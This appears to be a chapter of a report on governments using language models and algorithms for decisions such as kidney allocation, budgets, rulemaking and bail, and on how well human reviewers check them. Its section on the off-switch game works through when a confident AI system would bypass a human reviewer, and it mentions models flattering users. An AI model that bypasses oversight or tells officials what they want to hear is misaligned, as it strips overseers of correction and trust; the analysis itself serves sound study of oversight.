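Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Gets the Kidney?* that models can also be too consistent. In each case, they gave a model a few facts about two patients and asked which one should receive the only available kidney. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and compared their answers with people's answers from earlier experiments.

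In 14 cases that gave each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents, people chose the less popular patient about 17% of the time. When the researchers put the same cases to each model 60 times, the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time, depending on the model. When flipping a coin was also an option, people chose it in almost every kind of case, but most models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin with options such as "I need more information" made little difference.

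When patients differed in only one respect, models mostly chose as people did, preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They differed from people in how they combined several facts. People tended to put age first, but could still choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' ages. GPT-4o preferred the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but departed from people's choices once age or drinking differed too.

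The models differed most from people in cases where people disagreed with each other. When more than 90% of people chose the same patient, the models nearly always chose that patient too. In cases designed to be controversial, most models gave more weight than people did to the years of life gained and the hours a patient would work after the transplant, and less to how long the patient had waited.

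Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model with hundreds of people on the grounds that a hospital using a model would query that same model repeatedly. This is their reply to a possible objection that the comparison is unfair, since any one person might also give the same answer 60 times. An older patient has some chance with each of a hundred officials who disagree about age, but would lose every time if they all used a model that always prefers youth. Nobody had chosen this rule. If the public had, the consistency could be a virtue because like cases would be treated alike.

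The St. Louis rankings were erratic and the kidney choices rigid, probably because the small models in St. Louis had to weigh dozens of answers about each household, while the kidney cases had only a few facts. An agency that tests a model on simple examples could therefore be surprised by how the model handles real files.

### Dividing a national budget

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (April 2026), Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. The prompt gave the total and described problems such as youth unemployment in Spain and the arrival of refugees in Germany. Each model divided the money among 72 items in 12 areas, six times for each country. The researchers compared the results with approximate European spending.

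| Area | Actual share | Average of the models | Share if all 72 items received the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 14–15% | 7% |
| Health | 25–30% | 19% | 15% |
| Children and family | 8–10% | 6% | 8% |
| Employment | 5–6% | 11% | 10% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 8–9% | 10% |

Spain spends about 12.6% of its national income on pensions. Claude's average budget would cut this to 6.7%, and GPT-4o's to 2.1%. Either cut would break promises to millions of people who have already retired. The prompt didn't mention those promises, but a Spanish politician would already know about them.

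Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models reflect public debate, where housing and jobs get more attention than pensions. That may be right, but the list of budget items may instead have influenced the models unintentionally. It had seven items for housing and only five for pensions, and in most areas the models' averages are closer to an equal split across items than to actual spending. GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9% in Spain, when an equal split would have given them 6.9%.

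The comparison also exaggerates the models' error. The actual shares leave out education, but the models had to fund it from the same total, so they had less to give to other areas. Current spending is also a poor measure of what people want, since many Spaniards might like more money to go to housing.

The models' insensitivity to context is harder to defend. GPT-4o and DeepSeek produced almost the same budget for both countries. Only Claude adapted much, putting pensions ahead of health in Spain and health first in Germany. The share DeepSeek gave to health in Spain also ranged from 7% to 24% across six identical requests, a difference of about $66 billion that a minister who asked only once would not have seen.

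### How the question changes the answer

A request for a judgement can also determine which idea of fairness a model applies. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked models to imagine being one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. In one case, the pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket, together worth $73 to him. The share is *proportional* because it is worth more than a quarter of the total. It is also *envy-free* if the pirate values no other pirate's share more than his own.

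The researchers asked each of seven models 1,500 such questions, matching those that 150 people had answered. Some asked whether the share was acceptable, and others asked whether the pirate would rather keep it or swap. In the table, a decision to keep the share counts as judging it fair.

| | Judged fair when asked "Is it acceptable?" | Judged fair when asked "Keep or swap?" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
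| Phi-4 | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |

The written reasoning of three models helps explain the effect. They usually checked whether a share was proportional or envy-free when asked if it was acceptable, but when asked about a swap, they mostly considered only their own gain unless the division was already envy-free. A housing agency might see a similar change if it asked a model whether a family should trade places with the next one on the list instead of whether the family's place was acceptable.

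Most models were also stricter than people, rejecting many shares that were only roughly fair. They took over 80% of the swaps that would have helped both sides, while people took fewer than half. Some people gave something up to help another pirate, but most models never did. More capable models weren't closer to people's judgements. GPT-5.6-Terra matched 61% of individual answers, while the much smaller Phi-4 matched 67%.

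These results apply only indirectly to government, because the models judged their own shares and not what others should receive. The cases also left out need and merit, which matter in most public decisions.

### Training a model on human choices

Developers can *fine-tune* a model by training it further on examples of the answers they want. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 kidney allocation decisions by 132 people. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 58% of people's choices before fine-tuning and 77% after. When people could also choose to flip a coin, its accuracy rose from 45% to 66%.

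The fine-tuned models learned to choose the coin, but mostly at the wrong times. Over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Han and colleagues had less success with fine-tuning. Phi-4 mostly copied the most common human answer, and Gemma-3-27B became far less accurate on questions about swaps.

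A decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, predicted 78% of the kidney choices when trained on the same data, matching the best language model. A hospital could print the tree on a page for patients to read. When a decision depends on three known facts, a language model seems to add little and to make the decision harder to understand. It should have more of an advantage in messier cases, such as interpreting a letter that explains why a patient missed an appointment.

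### Drafting federal rules with Gemini

Governments have begun to use language models to write rules, a task with even fewer fixed criteria. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with its version of Google's Gemini. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals, and a single rule can take months or years to write.

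Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that Gemini should produce a draft within 20 minutes. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one: "We want good enough." He added, "We're flooding the zone." At a demonstration for more than 100 employees the previous month, a presenter had said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing.

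Supporters have a reasonable case for speed, since people can die while a needed safety rule waits. But if the department judges the project by how many drafts it produces and how fast, it is using a proxy that doesn't measure the quality of the rules. In the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation.

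Several employees thought the plan was irresponsible, because a mistake in a rule could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared Gemini to a high school intern. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, which left fewer people to catch mistakes. One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time.

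Later reports describe similar work elsewhere in the government. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) describes a tool, reported by the Treasury, that finds regulations to repeal and drafts the documents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to analyse public comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Former officials quoted there warn that courts may overturn actions linked to AI. In July, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) described increasing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. The most ambitious plan came from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, which wanted to use AI to remove half of all federal regulations but has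 since disbanded, according to the law blog Notice & Comment.

### What a fluent draft leaves undone

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain its final decision. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important consideration. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Transportation Department, which had repealed a rule requiring either automatic seat belts or airbags. The department had concluded that the belts might not work, but had never considered requiring airbags alone.

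The explanation goes in the preamble, which precedes the rule's legal text. There the agency shows that it weighed the alternatives and had good reasons for its choice. According to one employee, the presenter at the demonstration called most of what preambles contain "word salad", which overlooks this purpose. Gemini can write a paragraph rejecting airbags as too expensive even if nobody at the department has looked at the cost.

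The government's stated reasons for a decision should also be its real ones. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the government's explanation appeared contrived. Language models make such explanations easy to produce. When an official asks a model to draft the repeal of a rule, the decision has already been made, and the model supplies arguments for it. Ascher warns that models tend to tell users what they want to hear, and recommends that reviewers see the prompts as well as the draft. He quotes the lawyer Bridget Dooling, who worries that officials who don't do the writing may not think the decision through.

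An agency must respond to the significant comments on a proposed rule, which can number in the thousands, and a comment may matter because it raises something officials had overlooked. A model can summarise all the comments in an afternoon, but officials might have to read them anyway to be sure the summary omits nothing important, and then the model has saved no time. Ascher suggests testing models on comments from past rules, where the agency already knows which ones mattered.

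*AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes an experiment in which Diane Coyle and Aleksei Turobov compared five experts with several automated methods, including a 2024 version of GPT-4, at finding themes in 63 United Nations documents. The experts noticed unstated assumptions in the texts, while the models missed important context. The most automated GPT-4 method produced 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers reduced to nine using criteria they wrote themselves. An agency that sorts comments this way also has to decide which complaints to merge. If it files a hundred letters about wheelchair access under "cost and convenience", the officials who write the rule may never learn what those people wanted.

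Better models will probably miss less of what the comments say. But an accurate summary doesn't fulfill an agency's duty to consider the comments, because someone with the power to change the rule still has to decide whether an objection is good enough to change it.

### Law as a source of values

The best argument for using language models is that they have absorbed many of the values that a formula omits. A model reviewing Boston's school timetable might well have mentioned parents' work shifts. The kidney study partly supports this view, because the models chose as people did whenever nearly everyone agreed.

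In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Humans through Public Policy*, Nay and Daily (2022) propose training AI systems to learn from public policy, a more deliberate source than the whole of human writing. They argue that nobody can specify the right action for every situation, but that legislatures, regulators and courts have worked on this problem for centuries. Their rules, standards and precedents combine many citizens' preferences about many situations. AI systems would learn the purpose of these policies as well as their wording, much as a bank tries to teach its employees the purpose of financial regulation.

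Nay and Daily distinguish *comprehension*, doing a familiar task well with new data, from *understanding*, doing well at new tasks with little further training. For example, a model trained only on older privacy law would show understanding if it could read the European Union's data protection regulation and judge correctly whether a company's policy complied. Their own system predicted which companies a bill would help or hurt, and investors traded billions of dollars in products based on it, but they count this only as comprehension. The system's success is also little evidence about values, because an investor can predict who will profit from a bill without caring whether the bill is just.

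Models have improved greatly since 2022, and their knowledge of the law could prevent harm. The designers of Robodebt might have learned from a model that Australian social security law did not allow them to base a debt on averaged income, but this would have helped only if they had acted on it.

Law is an incomplete source of human values, though. Nay and Daily concede in a footnote that many important values aren't in public policy. The legal record also contains old injustices, which a model would need some other standard to recognise. Even good laws often use words such as "reasonable" that leave disputes open. A model can learn every use of that word and still not know how much safety Congress wanted for a given cost, because Congress may never have decided.

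### Knowing a value and having authority to weigh it

A model can take a value into account in simple cases without acting on it reliably. When two patients differed only in their number of dependents, GPT-4o favoured the one with more, but its choices no longer matched people's once other facts had to be weighed too. An agency therefore can't establish that a model will respect a value by asking the model to describe it. It has to test the model on many realistic cases, repeat them, and change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the names.

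Greater capability should help with both knowledge and consistency, although Han and colleagues found no steady improvement in agreement with people. But capability can't give a model the authority to decide between values. St. Louis puts the most vulnerable households first, while hospitals sorting emergency patients often favour those who would benefit most from treatment. Both are defensible, and reading every argument for each wouldn't show a model which one the people of St. Louis have chosen, so someone has to tell it.

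Giving a language model the rule reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the model still has to decide whether a man with heart disease in a shelter is more vulnerable than a mother sleeping in a car with two children. Caseworkers face the same choice and are also unelected, but a public body gave them the job, a supervisor can correct them, and a family can ask them for reasons. In the St. Louis experiment, GPT-4 at first declined to choose between households on the grounds that it was not qualified, and the researchers repeated the prompt until it chose.

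## Officials who check the machine

A government can keep the authority to weigh such values by having a machine recommend decisions and an official approve them. The official may also notice something the specification left out. Both advantages depend on how well she can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to examine when a machine has good reason to let a person stop it. In the model, a robot's goal is to maximise a person's utility, but it doesn't know exactly what she wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off.

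Suppose an AI system proposes replacing a benefit's paper form with an online one. The change has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the public and a 30% chance of being worth −20 because people without internet access stop applying. Leaving the form alone is worth 0.

| Who decides | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| A reviewer who is always right | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
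| A reviewer who errs a fifth of the time | 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 | 4.4 |
| A reviewer who approves everything | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| A reviewer who tosses a coin | 0.5 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20) | 0.5 |

A perfect reviewer adds 6 by stopping the change whenever it would do harm. A reviewer who approves everything adds nothing, even though an official signs every decision. Tossing a coin is worse than having no review, because a coin is as likely to stop a good change as a bad one. In this example, review helps only if the reviewer errs less than about 46% of the time.

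In general, the value of waiting for the reviewer is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is what the action is worth, π(U) is the chance that the reviewer allows an action of that worth, and E is the average over the robot's probability distribution for U. The second term is the most the robot could expect to achieve without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if she allows every good action and stops every bad one. It is positive if the robot is also unsure whether the action is good or bad.

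This result matters for the earlier remedy of revising an objective at regular intervals, which works only if the machine does not obstruct the revisions. A machine that is certain of its objective gains nothing from a person's veto and can't finish its task once switched off, whereas a machine that is uncertain about what people want can treat the veto as evidence that the action was bad. The off-switch game is a simple case of an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's utility but only the person knows what it is.

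The incentive to defer to a reviewer weakens as the machine becomes more confident. If the system in the example estimated a 95% chance of a good result, its expected payoff would be 8.5 from acting at once and 7.4 from deferring to a reviewer who errs a fifth of the time, so it would bypass her. If the true chance were still 70%, bypassing her would leave the public 3.4 worse off on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes bypass people. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident machine could wrongly bypass a competent official.

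The model also rests on favorable assumptions about reviewers. In it, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, although a tired clerk can misread an important file as easily as a trivial one. The person in the game decides about her own welfare, while an official decides about other people's and may also want to protect her career.

### What governments expect of reviewers

Many governments have assumed that their reviewers have good judgement without testing it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 documents that call for human oversight, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for two controversial kinds of risk score. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine. Another 14 stressed that staff were free to disagree with the algorithm, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without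 defining it. No policy required an agency to test beforehand whether people could catch the algorithm's mistakes.

Green concluded that people usually can't check an algorithm's output reliably. An agency often adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find its errors, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves. Training helps but does not solve the problem. Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning don't reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

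One of his findings gives particular reason to doubt that officials will supply the values a specification omits. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk relative to other considerations. A judge who should balance the score against the welfare of a defendant's children may therefore give their welfare less weight than she would have without the score.

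### Accepting bad advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine and overlook evidence against it. It can lead people to miss a problem the machine didn't flag or to follow its wrong advice.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured how a chatbot's advice affected 125 caseworkers from non-profit groups in Los Angeles. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, a US benefit that helps poor households buy food. The researchers based the questions on common errors in real cases. The 31 caseworkers who worked without the chatbot got only 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

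The suggestions helped on average. Caseworkers scored 57% with the least accurate chatbots and 76% with the most accurate. But on the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the share of correct answers depended heavily on which suggestion they saw:

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
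| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Many caseworkers who could have answered an easy question on their own got it wrong after reading an incorrect suggestion. Only four questions were easy, so the 30% figure is rough, but incorrect suggestions lowered accuracy at every level of difficulty.

Caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. The most accurate chatbots were right at least 96% of the time, so caseworkers would have scored about 20 points higher by copying every answer. They probably made both kinds of mistake because they couldn't judge the chatbot. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and how often they agreed with it did not depend noticeably on its quality. In the example of the online form, a reviewer who approved 70% of proposals regardless of their merit would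 produce an average value of 0.7, which is less than having no review would produce.

These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide their claims. Gosciak and colleagues also asked them not to look anything up, so an official with a policy manual and enough time might catch more errors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools but seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, all of which tested experts on work similar to their own. Five of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets at West Point followed an AI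 system's wrong advice on easy tasks an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public.

Officials might also defer selectively, accepting a machine's advice mainly when it confirms a prejudice. In Dutch experiments, 904 citizens who acted as decision-makers were more inclined to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. This pattern did not appear in a similar experiment with 1,345 civil servants, held soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials wary of such advice. Neither group showed automation bias in the experiments.

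### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also do harm by overriding a machine. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 54% of the cases where it recommended detention and 12% of those where it recommended release.

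A lenient judge will override more recommendations to detain than a strict one, even if the two agree about who is riskiest. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared misconduct among those 80 with misconduct among the 80 the algorithm scored as safest. As in the New York bail study, nobody knew how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers estimated this from judges who heard similar cases but released nearly everyone with those scores.

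On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The best judges had about as much experience as the others, but fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after someone awaiting trial was arrested for a serious violent crime, becoming much more likely to detain other defendants who were low-risk.

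Omitted-payoff bias could make some of these overrides look worse than they were, for example if judges were sparing parents from detention. But the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants. The study is therefore good evidence that most of these judges predicted misconduct poorly. As with the New York results, the finding may not apply to decisions with several legitimate aims.

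The judges also had little chance to learn anything the algorithm had missed. They usually made up their minds from a short written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

### Overrides that worked

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better at spotting errors. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them an algorithm that scored each call from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the county would later remove the child from home or receive another call. If the risk of removal scored 18 or more, the system labelled an investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

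A technical fault then made the system read some facts in the county's records as zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with staff's decisions. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Social workers then offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families investigated.

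Staff were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that had the mandatory label only because of the fault, compared with 66% of all calls with the label. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged these decisions mainly against the algorithm's corrected score, which could also be wrong about a family. Most of the errors were small.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the staff's success. The staff had heard the call and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. They also had time to check the records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the county introduced a score. New staff who have always worked with a score may lack that skill.

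Officials' opinions of a tool are a poor guide to whether it improves their work. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that drafts follow-up questions about unemployment claims in Colorado. Eight officials worked on past claims, using the model in some weeks but not others, and could edit its drafts. All eight called it useful. But the state's quality reviewers, who didn't know which sets of questions had been written with the model, showed no clear preference for those sets. Using the model saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could be due to chance.

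The reviewers did tend to prefer the questions that officials wrote without AI during the trial to those the state had originally sent. They chose the trial questions in 56% of comparisons and the originals in 26%. These eight officials may have been unusually skilled, or taken more care because researchers were watching. They also had no backlog to clear, so part of the improvement may have come from having enough time.

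### Responsibility without control

A machine's recommendation can protect the official who follows it. The economist Albright studied courts in Kentucky where judges received recommendations in some bail cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a mistake has milder consequences for a judge who was following official advice.

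Public scrutiny of the reviewer doesn't necessarily improve decisions either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the judges' own re-election. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

In other cases, the official takes the blame for a system that someone else chose. Green describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because facial recognition software misidentified him. The three companies behind the software blamed the people using it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

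Suppose a detective receives 100 matches from this software, of which four are right. She keeps all four and dismisses nine-tenths of the wrong ones. About ten innocent people remain under suspicion, more than twice as many as the guilty. More careful work would have helped in the Detroit case, but the people who bought the software had made the detective's job nearly impossible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

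Courts have also relied on human discretion to excuse doubtful systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have given the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and must be good enough to justify the change if it does. This is slightly too simple, because a score could reasonably be one factor among several. But he is right that letting judges ignore a score does not make it accurate.

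### Justifying the system before using it

Green would therefore make agencies justify an important system before they use it. They would first have to consider whether it is unacceptable however accurate it is, as some critics argue about facial recognition by police. Its role would then depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
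|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if tests show that it improves their decisions |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if tests show that it improves their decisions | People decide alone |

Calculating a fee could belong in the top left, while waiving it for hardship belongs on the right. Green proposes that an agency planning to rely on human reviewers test them with the system, starting with laypeople in a laboratory and then using its own staff. The agency would publish its reasons and evidence, and an elected body or the public would have to approve them.

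This approach puts responsibility on the people who choose the system. But it could also protect bad human decisions if agencies had to prove that an algorithm works but never that their current practice does. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and Amsterdam's caseworkers kept their own biases after the city abandoned Smart Check. A fair test would compare officials alone, the algorithm alone, and the two together.

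The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) gives US states similar advice. It argues that too many leaders plan how to introduce an AI system before asking whether to use one at all.

### What the law requires

The best-known legal rule on human review is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Green warned that an agency might avoid this rule by having someone approve each decision without reading it. European and British regulators had already advised that such token approval would not be enough to avoid it.

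The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a welfare agency may fall under Article 22 if its officials almost always follow a risk score, even though they sign each decision.

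The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including those public bodies use to decide who receives essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject or reverse outputs, and stop the systems. The Act also requires organisations using the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for such systems until December 2027 at the latest.

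Britain has moved towards reviewing automated decisions after they are made. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make many more important decisions by machine alone, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. But they must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. The Act treats a decision as solely automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement in it. Green's objection to review on request applies here. People must first notice that a decision is wrong and have the means to challenge it, and they may be harmed while they wait.

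In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, operator training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies can waive the requirements in some circumstances, and the memorandum does not bind the states, which handle most applications for food stamps and Medicaid. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that states are increasingly using AI in such programmes, and that advocates see little evidence of safeguards.

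### Conditions for a real check

The law can require an official to review a decision, but her employer determines how much time she has. A clerk who handles 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, including the time it takes to open the file. If an agency buys an AI system to employ fewer clerks, it may save money by cutting the time needed for proper review. The limits discussed earlier, on a system's data and on how many people it may select, can reduce the harm even when reviewers are rushed.

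She also needs information that the machine did not produce. The hotline staff could compare a score with the original records and with what the caller told them. A clerk who sees only a language model's summary of a file can't tell what the summary omitted. Green reports promising results from asking people for a provisional decision before they see the algorithm's recommendation. This takes nearly as long as deciding without the algorithm, but an agency could do it for a random sample of cases.

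An official's authority to reject a system's recommendation means little if rejecting it is harder for her than accepting it. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to close a high-scoring case but not to investigate it. This may be sensible when a child could be in danger, but in a system that looks for welfare fraud, the same rule would push officials towards suspecting people. Reviewers also need a way to stop the whole system when they notice a pattern of errors. Cancelling one false debt under Australia's Robodebt scheme did not correct the thousands of other letters based on the same calculation.

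Written reasons help only if they record what the official actually considered, so she should name the facts in the file that persuaded her, whether or not she follows the machine's recommendation. To appeal, the person affected needs to know those reasons and what part the machine played. A different reviewer should then decide the case afresh, preferably before seeing the score. If the case concerns a debt, the agency should stop collecting it until the appeal is over.

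Audits should check whether overrides are correct, not only count them. Some regulators treat a reviewer's constant agreement with the machine as a sign that the machine is really deciding, which gives agencies a reason to want more overrides. But if a machine is right in 98% of cases, only 2% need an override, so a reviewer who overrode it in 20% would be wrong in at least 18% of all cases.

A better audit would include decisions where the official agreed with the machine, and would plant a few recommendations that the auditors know to be wrong. The fault in Allegheny County produced such recommendations by accident. Auditors should also read officials' reasons for overriding the machine rather than score every override against its objective, since an official may have acted on a value that the objective omits. If a dozen officials have each waived a deadline for applicants who were in hospital,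 the agency should consider adding that exception to the specification, so that the next applicant's loan or benefit doesn't depend on which official handles the case.

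## Letting the public choose and revise the objective

Adding an exception to the specification changes the rule for everyone, and officials or contractors have usually controlled what the specification includes. Researchers have tested giving some of this control to the people who live under the rule, either by letting them vote on it or by using AI to help them agree on what they want.

### Training a rule on votes

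*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an AI system could find a way of sharing money that most of the people affected would vote for. Participants played an online game for real money.

Four people play a game for ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, usually a smaller one. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6, and a rule divides it among the players. If everyone gets an equal share, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing and still receives a share of what the others put in.

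Suppose the rich player gives 5 of 10 coins, two poorer players give all 4 of theirs, and the last gives none. The fund grows from 13 coins to 20.8, and three common ideas of fairness divide it differently:

| Player | Equal shares | In proportion to coins given | In proportion to the fraction given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich player, gave 5 of 10 | 5.2 | 8 | 4.2 |
| Two poorer players, each gave 4 of 4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
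| Last player, gave 0 of 4 | 5.2 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule had a drawback when people played under it. With equal shares, contributions fell over time. Paying players by the number of coins they gave left them very unequal. Paying them by the fraction of their coins they gave encouraged the poorer players to contribute, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat.

The researchers developed their own rule in four steps:

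1. They recorded how people played and voted.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate those people.
3. A second AI system tried out rules on the imitated players and adjusted them to win more votes.
4. New people played ten rounds under the AI system's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use in a final paid game. The researchers added these results to their data and repeated the process.

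| Rival to the AI system's rule | Votes for the AI system's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins given | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction given | 54.5% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. The AI system's rule also paid players mainly according to the fraction they gave, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. In the most unequal games, the rule did no better than paying by the fraction given.

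Three of the four voters were poorer players, so a rule could have tried to win votes by taking from the rich player. The researchers trained another system on simulated players who cared only about their own money, and it did roughly that. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57.2% of people preferred the original rule. But voting protected the rich player only because the others needed that player's coins. Welfare claimants have nothing comparable to withhold from the majority. Koster and colleagues accept that their method could favour a majority over a minority, and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, similar to those in law.

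They also state that their results "do not imply support for a form of 'AI government'". They see the method as a way to discover policies, which elected people would then carry out. This caution is justified, because a vote count is also a proxy. In the game, the system could win votes only by changing the payouts, and players felt the effects within minutes. Outside the game, a system that also wrote campaign leaflets could win votes by persuasion, and voters may not feel the effects of a pension reform for years.

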